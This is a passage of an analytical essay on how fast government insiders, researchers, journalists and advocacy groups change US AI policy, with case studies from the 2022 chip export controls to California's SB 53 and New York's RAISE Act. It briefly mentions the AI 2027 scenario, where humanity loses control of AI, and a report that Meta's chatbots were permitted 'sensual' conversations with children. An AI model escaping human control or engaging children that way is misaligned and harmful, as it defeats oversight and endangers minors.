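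Officials may also have influence that nobody outside notices. For the 2019 guide, 80,000 Hours interviewed mid-level and senior federal employees, most of whom could name a large positive effect of their work. They said they had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm than made something remarkable happen. 80,000 Hours couldn't check these accounts, and people tend to believe their own careers mattered. But the accounts are plausible, because a draft rule passes through many hands before publication, and an official who spots a mistake can fix it with one email.

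80,000 Hours also says that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. It gives no data for this, and it exists to encourage people to enter such careers. The claim is probably truer of people who already know a lot about AI than of the intern.

### Political appointees and state legislatures

Political appointees can start near the top. The executive branch has roughly 4,000 of them, including about 225 in the Executive Office of the President. An administration looks for people with strong connections to it and checks their politics, and nominees for the most senior posts need Senate confirmation. Someone the president's advisers already trust may gain influence within weeks. Everyone else has to earn that trust first, usually by working for a campaign, a congressional office or a friendly think tank. 80,000 Hours says these posts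 are rarely a first job for anyone without unusually good connections.

Most appointments come at the start of an administration. The next one begins in January 2029, which is too late for someone who expects the important decisions to be made before then. Vacancies come up sooner because many appointees leave early, but someone who has donated to the other party may not be eligible for them.

80,000 Hours says state government jobs are generally less competitive than federal ones and often bring responsibility earlier. But many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year. Texas does most of its lawmaking in five months every two years, and its next regular session starts in January 2027. Anyone who misses it will probably have to wait until January 2029, a wait about as long as it takes to become a legislative assistant in Congress. California's legislature meets for most of the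 year, so a newcomer there can start almost any time.

### Fellowships

Fellowships let people with technical knowledge skip most of this ladder. A nonprofit recruits and trains them, finds a government office to host them and usually pays them, so the office gets an expert for free. The two best known for AI are the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress.

The Horizon Fellowship is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service and places people in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the timetable for the 2027 group:

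1. Applications closed on 30 August 2026. Applicants answered written questions, then faced interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.
2. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
3. From January to March 2027, fellows train part-time and remotely while keeping their current jobs. They learn how the government works and practise writing memos.
4. In April and May they approach host offices and interview with them. Horizon makes introductions, and nearly all fellows find a place.
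5. Most start work in the summer, about ten months to a year after applying.

Horizon fellows serve for 12 months and may get a second term. Horizon pays them $130,000 a year, or at least $190,000 for senior fellows. The host office directs all their work, so they can pursue Horizon's priorities or their own only if the office agrees. Critics still object to private money paying for government staff.

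Horizon's junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' work experience and no PhD, can only go to think tanks, so a recent graduate who takes this route starts outside government. They serve for six months. Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, but this includes people who stayed outside government.

In 2026, Horizon also created a quicker programme for experienced people, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. It aimed to place fellows in executive branch offices as soon as possible, and applications closed on 22 July (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Most candidates would have at least two to six years of relevant experience. Horizon preferred people who had already held a security clearance, because they could start much sooner.

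TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and committees. Applications for fellowships starting in January 2027 closed on 28 June 2026, according to its *Upskilling Government with Tech Talent*. Fellows begin with about three weeks of orientation and choose an office with TechCongress's help. They then report to a senior staffer until October and do much the same work as other congressional staff, according to *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*. A separate programme for people with at least eight years' experience ran throughout 2026.

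That work can include legislation. TechCongress says its fellows supported Senator John Thune's 2023 bill requiring companies to assess the impacts of their AI, and contributed to a data-sharing measure that became law as part of the CHIPS and Science Act. It doesn't say how different either text would have been without them. TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* reports that 30 of the 123 fellows placed so far became full-time congressional staff. The rest, about three-quarters, went elsewhere in the public and private sectors or are still fellows.

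Anyone who decides in December 2026 to work in government has just missed both programmes. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* lists summer 2027 as the next time to apply, with fellowships starting in January 2028. If Horizon keeps its current schedule, its next fellows will start in summer 2028. The dates below are rough estimates, and the last column allows a few months for settling in.

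| Way in | Likely start after deciding in December 2026 | First realistic chance to affect a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced specialist hired by an agency | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| Congressional intern who is promoted quickly | Early 2027 | 2029 |
| TechCongress fellow | January 2028 | Spring 2028 |
| Horizon fellow in government | Summer 2028 | Late 2028 |
| Appointee in the next administration | January 2029 | Spring 2029 |

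We can use the model from the previous section to estimate the value of a short placement. Suppose a TechCongress fellow becomes useful in March 2028, 15 months after deciding, and leaves at the end of October, in month 23. At 3 units a month, which is generous for a newcomer, the fellow earns 24 units in those eight months. An outsider who began in December 2026 and earns 1 unit a month after month 6 has only 17 by then, but reaches 24 in month 30 and keeps earning. Unless the fellowship leads to another post, the fellow is therefore ahead only from about month 20 to month 30.

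### Temporary assignments and special hiring rules

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can also borrow an employee of a university, a state government or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, and can extend the assignment for two more. The agency and the employer sign an agreement covering the duties and who pays the salary. There is no open competition, and the employee normally has a job to go back to. This suits a professor or think tank researcher whom an agency already wants, but it doesn't help someone without an employer or a contact in the agency.

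Agencies can speed up ordinary hiring too. Where OPM finds a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates, it can grant direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans. OPM did this for several kinds of technical AI job after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. But in 2024, 26% of hiring managers didn't know about the hiring flexibilities available to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OPM is now also exploring AI tools for its hiring systems, Robles (2026) reported in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*. Neither direct hiring nor these tools would remove the background check.

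The UK has shown that a government can hire technical staff quickly when ministers care enough. In June 2023 it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair a new AI taskforce, which then had one full-time researcher specialising in frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had £100 million of initial funding, the prime minister's support and permission to pay well above normal civil service rates.

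Those recruits were testing the leading companies' models within months, but they were already experts, and the government was building a new organisation around them. A policy generalist who joined an established British department that year would have taken much longer to get up to speed. The institute had no power to stop a company releasing a model, so its researchers could report their findings to ministers but couldn't act on them themselves.

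### How insiders lose their influence

Getting into government quickly is not much use to someone who leaves soon after. In fiscal year 2023, before the recent cuts, 33,802 civil servants quit within their first year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. White House appointments often end well before the administration does. Congressional staff lose their jobs when their boss loses an election, and many legislative assistants leave after a year or two.

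High turnover also makes fast promotion possible. An intern can become a legislative assistant in two years only because legislative assistants keep leaving. The 2026 elections will put defeated members' staff out of work when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but new members will be filling whole offices. That makes December 2026 an unusually good time to apply.

The federal cuts of 2025 were much larger. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 386,826 people left the federal workforce and about 122,000 joined (Fortune, 2026). Only about 17,000 of the departures were formal layoffs, and the vast majority were resignations or retirements. Thousands of those who left were still on probation, with less than a year in their posts. Probationary staff have fewer protections, so a government that wants to shrink quickly tends to cut them first.

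This affected AI policy at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees. The AI institute was barely a year old, so many of its recruits were at risk, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month. NIST ultimately dismissed about 70 people, according to press reports in March. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness. The institute was still testing models in 2026.

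An official who joined the institute in 2024 to work on AI safety could therefore have lost their job within months, or kept it and found that the work had changed. The model in the previous section treats losing a post and losing influence as the same thing, but an official can lose influence while keeping the post.

Career officials have become easier to remove since then. In February 2026, OPM finalised a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees who influence policy. Agencies can dismiss employees in this category without the usual procedures and appeals, and OPM estimated that it could cover about 50,000 jobs. In June, OPM changed the rules on suitability for federal employment, giving agencies more scope to raise concerns about current employees. Government Executive reported that unions sued in August over this rule and another on performance and firing.

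These changes weaken one of the main reasons to choose a civil service job over a political appointment, which is that the job outlasts the president. Schedule Policy/Career is aimed at people who shape policy, which is the work that someone trying to influence AI policy would want. A technician who runs model tests is probably safer than an adviser who recommends what to do about the results.

Many of the people who run federal hiring are new to their own jobs. In January 2026, nearly half of the chief personnel officers and deputies on the government's coordinating council had been in their roles for less than a year, according to the CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

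### What insiders give up

80,000 Hours says all White House staff, including career civil servants, must advance the administration's policies whatever they personally think. They can argue in private before a decision, but afterwards they have to help carry it out, find other work or resign.

Working for an administration requires some people to compromise much more than others. Someone who wants lighter regulation of AI may never have to defend a policy they dislike if the administration wants the same. In that administration, someone who wants stricter rules may spend two years drafting arguments against them. They might still do some good by improving the details of policy, but they could have worked at a think tank and argued for the rules they wanted.

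The limits on public speech are partly legal. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. They have more freedom when they speak as private citizens on matters of public concern, though courts weigh that freedom against the employer's interests. The Hatch Act bars federal employees from campaigning at work or running in partisan elections. Whistleblower laws protect officials who report lawbreaking or serious danger, but not those who merely disagree with a policy.

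Public dissent can be risky for government employees even outside working hours. In July 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed an open letter criticising the administration's policies. An AI researcher at a think tank could sign a similar letter and be invited to discuss it in Congress the next day.

Congressional aides may speak only for the member they work for, and their best work usually appears under somebody else's name. Fellows accept much the same terms. The American Political Science Association, which runs another congressional fellowship, lets fellows do a little research in their own time but bars any activity that would conflict with their role in the office.

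Federal conflict-of-interest law also bars executive branch employees from working on matters that would affect their own investments, so a former AI company engineer may have to sell shares or stay out of the decisions they know most about. For someone who holds stock in a private company, this can delay or prevent a move into government.

Some restrictions continue after the job ends. Former officials must still protect classified information, and those who had access to it often have to submit their writing for review before publication. Senior executive branch officials generally can't lobby their old department for a year after leaving. They can give interviews and write articles, but someone who resigns over AI policy in 2027 may be unable to approach their former colleagues about it until 2028.

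## How soon does outside research and journalism change policy?

For people working outside government, most of the delay comes after publication, before a proposal reaches someone with the authority to act on it. In the best-documented AI case, that took almost three years. Congress has responded to journalism within a day, but with an investigation rather than a new rule.

### How a paper reaches an official

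Outside work changes policy fastest through someone who already trusts its author. A congressional aide with two days to prepare a briefing on chip exports will call an analyst they know. Think tanks work hard at these relationships. The commission behind the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), for example, had members of Congress as honorary co-chairs, including Senator Todd Young. The role probably makes Young's staff more likely to open the report, though it doesn't commit him to anything.

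Testimony is more formal, with a committee inviting a witness to submit a written statement for the public record and answer questions. In 2022 Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control regime to a commission that advises Congress on China, according to CSET, the think tank where she worked. Members can ignore a witness's proposal as easily as a paper.

Some outsiders write the legal text themselves, because an aide who covers many subjects on deadline can use a page of statutory language more easily than a 60-page study. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up, included draft legislation in its final report in March 2021. Other proposals stay on a website until a policy change becomes possible and an official looks for ideas.

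All of this is easier for people officials have heard of. Junior think tank jobs are scarce, and even graduates of top universities can spend months applying for them. New analysts need two or three months to become useful, and many spend much of their time organising events and helping a senior colleague. The six-month ramp-up assumed earlier for the outside route is therefore realistic for a specialist who can publish under their own name straight away, but a new graduate will probably need a year or more.

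### From a 2019 paper to the chip controls of 2022

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. That December, CSET analyst Saif Khan published a short brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*. Khan (2019) identified photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, as China's main weak point. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the advanced versions. Without these machines and other American and Japanese tools, he argued, Chinese factories would eventually be able to make only chips several generations behind those used for leading AI. But he warned that export controls could cost equipment makers revenue and provoke retaliation, and he left a full assessment for later.

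Four months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse most licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment to China. They wanted democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese chip factories would have a smaller market.

Officials in the first Trump administration were testing the legal tools for export controls before the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended such controls on China in 2021. In 2020, they used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei.

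By 2021 Khan, CSET's founding director Jason Matheny, and their colleagues Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had joined the Biden administration. Chris McGuire, who had led research at NSCAI while on loan from the State Department, had also joined. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that they had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start work on equipment controls. That was about a year after Khan's first brief.

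Finishing the policy took far longer. According to the Carnegie Endowment's study of Biden's China strategy (2026), the National Security Council's top committee approved the approach in summer 2021, and a first plan was ready late that year. The Treasury then argued that China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese companies still depended on American technology. Chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan. Biden sided with his security advisers, but talks with the Dutch and Japanese were moving slowly.

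Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and China responded by firing missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told Carnegie's researchers that this "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the export controls. On 26 August, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its best AI chips to China. The full rule followed on 7 October. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has dealt with public comments.

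The rule appeared 34 months after Khan's brief. The CSET authors spent about 13 of those months outside government, and they or their colleagues spent the other 21 working on the controls from inside. If an outsider had given themselves two years from December 2019, work on the controls would have begun within that time, but the rule would have appeared ten months after it ended.

The controls have also proved easier to weaken than to create. In August 2025, President Trump reversed his own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By then the administration had made deep cuts to the National Security Council, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was dealing directly with the president. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a considerably better chip.

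### How much credit does CSET deserve?

Gregory Allen, an analyst at a rival think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside the administration working on these policies. The dates and careers support his claim, but the rule itself matches what CSET had published less closely.

Officials kept the idea of restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment but reworked most of the rest. Khan and Flynn had wanted China to keep buying chips for commercial use, but the rule cut off the best AI chips altogether. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to bar equipment sales. The United States instead acted alone, and the other two agreed to follow in January 2023. The rule's equipment controls were also narrower than the paper's, targeting factories that made much more advanced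 chips.

The administration might also have done something similar without CSET. Trump's officials had already blacklisted China's largest chipmaker and pressed the Dutch to hold back their best machines. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) named Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls, and he hadn't come from CSET. Without a worked-out plan, though, the controls might have come later or targeted individual companies, or the Treasury might even have won the argument.

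80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* uses CSET as its model of success but says it is usually hard to tell whether a given piece of research affected a policy. Researchers can randomly choose which legislators receive a briefing and compare how they vote, but they can't observe what would have happened in 2022 without Khan's papers. The people who know most are also poor judges of influence, because officials like to think their ideas changed history and think tanks need successes to show their funders.

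CSET probably mattered a good deal, mainly by supplying people who arrived with a plan. The papers may have had their biggest effect by helping the researchers who wrote them get government jobs. Think tank staff commonly move into government in Washington. By January 2018, at least 66 employees and alumni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had joined the first Trump administration. If the chip controls count as a win for outside work, they do so with the caveat that the researchers finished that work as officials.

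### *AI 2027* and the vice president

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a story about how the next few years might go. AI companies automate their own research. In one ending they then keep racing and humanity loses control, and in the other they slow down. *AI 2027* describes the scenario as a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation".

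On 15 May, the podcast Interesting Times with Ross Douthat released *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with the paper's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Six days later, Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the paper. It had reached him within seven weeks of its publication, although none of its authors worked for the government. Most papers never reach such a senior official, but this one was already popular. Rodriguez and Cox, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put its readership in the millions.

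Commentators disagreed about how much Vance had taken from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #117*, thought Vance was thinking seriously about AI. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* credited him with engaging with the subject but found his answers complacent. Asked about people becoming obsolete, Vance said that cash machines had led to more bank tellers in America. Slow Boring pointed out that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could risk one if China carried on.

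There is little sign that any decision followed. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about removing regulation and building faster. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still described it as unclear how Vance's thinking might translate into policy. That month the White House became more cautious, issuing an order on AI security and a national security memorandum (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). But this was 14 months after *AI 2027*, and by then officials had seen a year of much stronger models.

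On 29 September, Vance was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump put him on a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance may now be in a position to use what he read, but it would be a stretch to say the scenario led to his appointment.

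*AI 2027* also gave him very few policies to adopt, because the AI Futures Project left its detailed policy recommendations for a later project. The 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI. In Kingdon's terms, *AI 2027* described a problem without offering a proposal. Describing the problem may still have been worthwhile, since officials rarely look for solutions to problems they haven't noticed.

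Outside work can get attention even faster than it did from Vance. In March 2025, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on the smuggling of AI chips into China. Hammond told The Wire China that within an hour of its publication, Nvidia asked him for a meeting. Nvidia did not persuade him, and it continued to say there was no evidence of smuggling.

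### When a news story comes first

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, opened an investigation and demanded the company's records. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of their chatbots on children.

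There is strong evidence that the story caused Hawley's investigation, since he acted within a day and cited it in his letter to Meta. The evidence that it led to the commission's orders is much weaker, because the commission had plenty of other reasons to act. By September, bereaved parents were suing chatbot companies and dozens of state attorneys general had written to the industry. The investigation and the orders only gathered information. Meta changed its own policy before the story was published.

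In October 2024, journalists reported that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that increased its scrutiny of chip factories and their customers. The Wire China reports this sequence but doesn't show that the news led to the rule. TSMC had itself alerted the Commerce Department, so officials would have known about the problem without the press coverage.

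Reporters also need time to ramp up, and counting from a story's publication date leaves that time out. Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the Meta article, had covered the company for years. A newcomer can publish within days of joining a newsroom, but few people leak documents to a reporter they don't know.

| Outside work | Official response | Delay | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|---|
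| Khan's brief, December 2019 | Work on equipment controls begins, around the end of 2020 | About 1 year | Good |
| Khan's brief, December 2019 | Chip export rule, October 2022 | 34 months | Good, but the authors had become officials |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Vance says he has read it, May 2025 | 7 weeks | Certain, but no decision |
| Meta chatbot story, August 2025 | Senate investigation | 1 day | Very good |
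| Meta chatbot story, August 2025 | Federal Trade Commission orders | 4 weeks | Moderate |
| TSMC story, October 2024 | Rule on chip factories, January 2025 | 3 months | Weak |

The fast responses in the table required very little of officials. They could read a paper or demand documents without other agencies' agreement, whereas the chip rule had to get past the Treasury, two allied governments and some of America's most valuable companies.

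### A good proposal that went nowhere

The NSCAI report that called for chip controls also proposed a United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modeled roughly on the military academies. Students would do several years of technical work in government in return for their degrees. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Congress often took its advice. Almost everyone in Washington acknowledged the problem the academy was meant to address, but five years later the academy still did not exist.

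Both proposals came from the same authors in the same document, so reputation can't explain why one succeeded. The chip controls needed no new law, and people who believed in them had just taken the relevant jobs. The academy needed a statute, a campus and yearly funding, and no crisis made it urgent. When time is short, an outsider's proposal is much more likely to matter if officials can carry it out under existing powers than if it has to go through Congress.

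### Does one success make up for many failures?

Some people in AI governance share Andrew Selee's view that governments rarely adopt think tanks' policies. Several experts have told 80,000 Hours that a lot of research in the field may prove useless, and 80,000 Hours adds that results take a long time to appear.

Defenders of outside research usually argue that one large success can make up for many reports that go unread. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, helped to develop and promote a plan to make infant formula companies bid against each other for contracts with a federal nutrition programme. By the mid-2010s, this was saving the programme about $1.8 billion a year.

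Both views can be right, but they matter differently to a funder and to someone choosing a job. Suppose each proposal has a 5% chance of adoption and an analyst produces four in two years. The chance that governments adopt at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If each adoption is worth 90 units of influence, the analyst gains 18 units on average, the same as the outsider in the earlier model has gained by month 24. But about four in five such analysts would have no proposals adopted. A funder who pays for five of them has a 64% chance of at least one adoption.

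Short timelines weaken the reply, because the largest successes also tend to be slow. If the 5% chance is spread over three or four years, much of it falls after the decisions have been made. A large success can also do a lot of harm, as CSET's would have if the Treasury was right that cutting China off would mainly lead it to make its own chips.

### Who pays for the research?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave CSET $55 million to open in 2019. The foundation's main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are among the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation has also paid for Horizon fellows in Congress and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which holds CSET up as an example to its readers. Because they share a funder, 80,000 Hours is not a neutral judge of CSET, though the example may still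 be a good one.

Critics say this money lets one group of donors decide which AI risks Washington worries about. *Politico* made that case in an October 2023 report on Horizon fellows working on AI in Senate offices. Defenders reply that Congress has few experts of its own, and that most of the other people offering to explain AI to it work for AI companies. Both points seem fair. A foundation can have influence by choosing which questions analysts are paid to study, even if it never dictates a conclusion.

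Sometimes the pressure is more direct. In *The Ideas Industry* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Drezner recalled a think tank boss who seemed to be working backwards from the conclusion he wanted. Companies and foreign governments also pay for think tank research, and many institutions publish donor lists that applicants can read before an interview. Applicants can also ask how long the grant lasts, because an analyst on a two-year grant may lose their post just as officials start to return their calls.

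## How soon do advocacy groups change policy?

Unlike most think tanks, advocacy groups pick a particular bill and try to get it passed or stopped. In the best-known AI cases, stopping legislation was much faster than passing it. A broad coalition helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws in seven weeks, while the groups behind California's AI safety law needed almost 20 months from their first bill to the governor's signature. In both cases, politicians and their staff decided the final text.

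### What the groups do

Some groups write bills. In California, an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which means it proposes or helps draft the text, then works with the legislator who introduces it to get it passed. Legislators there must introduce most bills by February, and the governor signs or vetoes them by early autumn, so even a bill that goes smoothly takes about eight months. A group that finds a willing legislator in April may have to wait until the next year to have its bill introduced.

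Lobbying can be quicker. A lobbyist can sometimes get a clause changed in the few days before a committee vote, but only if the committee's staff already take their calls. Company executives may even be able to call the governor. 80,000 Hours warns that in Congress, even a bill with majority support can stall for months or years because it doesn't suit the leadership. These delays help explain why AI safety groups have had their main successes in the states.

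Coalitions take weeks or months to build, because every union, church and parents' group has to agree to sign. They show legislators which voters would notice a vote for or against a bill. Phone calls, adverts and open letters work fastest when a vote is already scheduled.

Election spending has the longest delay, since someone who wins a seat in November 2026 can't vote until January 2027. But a politician who fears hostile advertising may change their vote today. Most election money aimed at AI policy goes through super PACs, which rely heavily on that fear. They can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

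### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause critical harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, and to take precautions. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

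Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. *SB 1047 was vetoed* (ThomasW, 2024) quotes the list of supporters they gathered, which includes more than 70 academics, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, 180 artists, several large unions and 77% of California voters. The voter figure deserves some caution because it comes from the sponsors' own press release.

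The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 to 1. In August Wiener amended it on industry advice, dropping a proposed state regulator and the penalty of perjury. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The technology industry also lobbied intensely against the bill, as Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, argued that the bill would burden open-source developers and make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. Nancy Pelosi and several other Californians in Washington also opposed it, and Tech Policy Press called their opposition a blow to the bill's prospects.

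Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the risks were real and that California might need its own rules, but said those rules had to be based on evidence. He also objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill.

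The sponsors had spent nearly eight months helping to win 78 votes across the two chambers, and then lost the bill to a veto. The legislature could have overridden it, but it hasn't overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

Newsom then asked a group of researchers to recommend how California should regulate frontier AI, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around their report. This time he worked with the governor's office and approached the big AI companies, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill near the end of the session, and OpenAI and Meta didn't publicly oppose it. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after the veto.

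Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the law as the end of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener, Economic Security California Action itself, Encode and the Safe AI Project. The campaigners deserve some of the credit. Without SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, there would probably have been no working group, and SB 53 kept CalCompute and whistleblower protections from that earlier bill.

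But it asks much less of companies. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to write into law the safety commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily. The researchers Newsom had chosen probably influenced its main requirements more than the sponsors did. Most of those researchers also worked outside government, but the governor had asked for their advice.

### New York's RAISE Act

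New York Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Like California's laws, it targeted developers of the most advanced models. Both chambers passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't decide on it until late December, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's governors have unusual power at this stage. They often agree to sign a bill only if the legislature promises to amend it in the next session. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened the negotiations by offering to replace the whole text with something almost identical to SB 53. Legislators refused, and talks stalled for a while. Legislative leaders eventually won back some of what they had lost. For example, developers in New York must report a serious safety incident within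 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. But the maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million.

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The order evidently didn't deter her. On 27 March 2026 she signed the promised amendments, which covered fewer developers, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The bill will have taken 22 months from introduction to enforcement, so someone with a two-year timeline who had helped to draft it would have almost no time left to see whether it worked.

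Industry groups couldn't stop the act, but they had a lot of influence on its wording. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes Hochul's changes partly to aggressive lobbying by technology companies and others. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, thanked her for matching California's law and sparing companies a patchwork of state rules.

SB 1047 therefore influenced policy slowly and indirectly. The governor vetoed the bill, but it led to a working group and to SB 53, which became the model for much of New York's law. SB 1047's sponsoring groups could not have planned this in February 2024, and anyone who judged them at the end of their first year would have recorded a failure.

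### The 99 to 1 vote

The seven-week campaign began on 11 May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into the president's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill eleven days later. Opponents then had to get the ban removed from the bill before the Senate voted.

Child safety groups, unions, AI safety organisations and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon all lobbied against the ban. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter opposing it, and 17 Republican governors later signed another. Many of the most useful opponents therefore worked inside state governments, which stood to lose powers under the ban.

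The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, under which the ban would last five years and have exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Advocacy groups and conservative activists said the exceptions were too weak to protect anybody. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

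The vote count makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had clearly lost, and some of the other senators who voted to remove it would have supported a different version. No one can separate the groups' influence on Blackburn from that of Tennessee's politicians and musicians, and controlled studies of lobbying can't determine how much the groups mattered in a single case like this one.

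The opponents succeeded quickly because they didn't need to agree on how to regulate AI, only that Congress shouldn't stop the states from doing it. They also had a clear target and a date for the vote, and the compromise failed once its backers lost one important ally.

The other side can try again after such a victory. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to block state AI laws. The annual defence bill was one option, but it passed without the ban. The president's December order followed.

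In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered the opponents mandatory twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in return for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. Unions and consumer advocates still objected to the 269-page draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that at least one safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

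By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that regulation might not come quickly. In late November the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws. It had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is expensive for a small organisation, which has to defeat every attempt because its opponents need only one success.

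### A hundred supporters and no law

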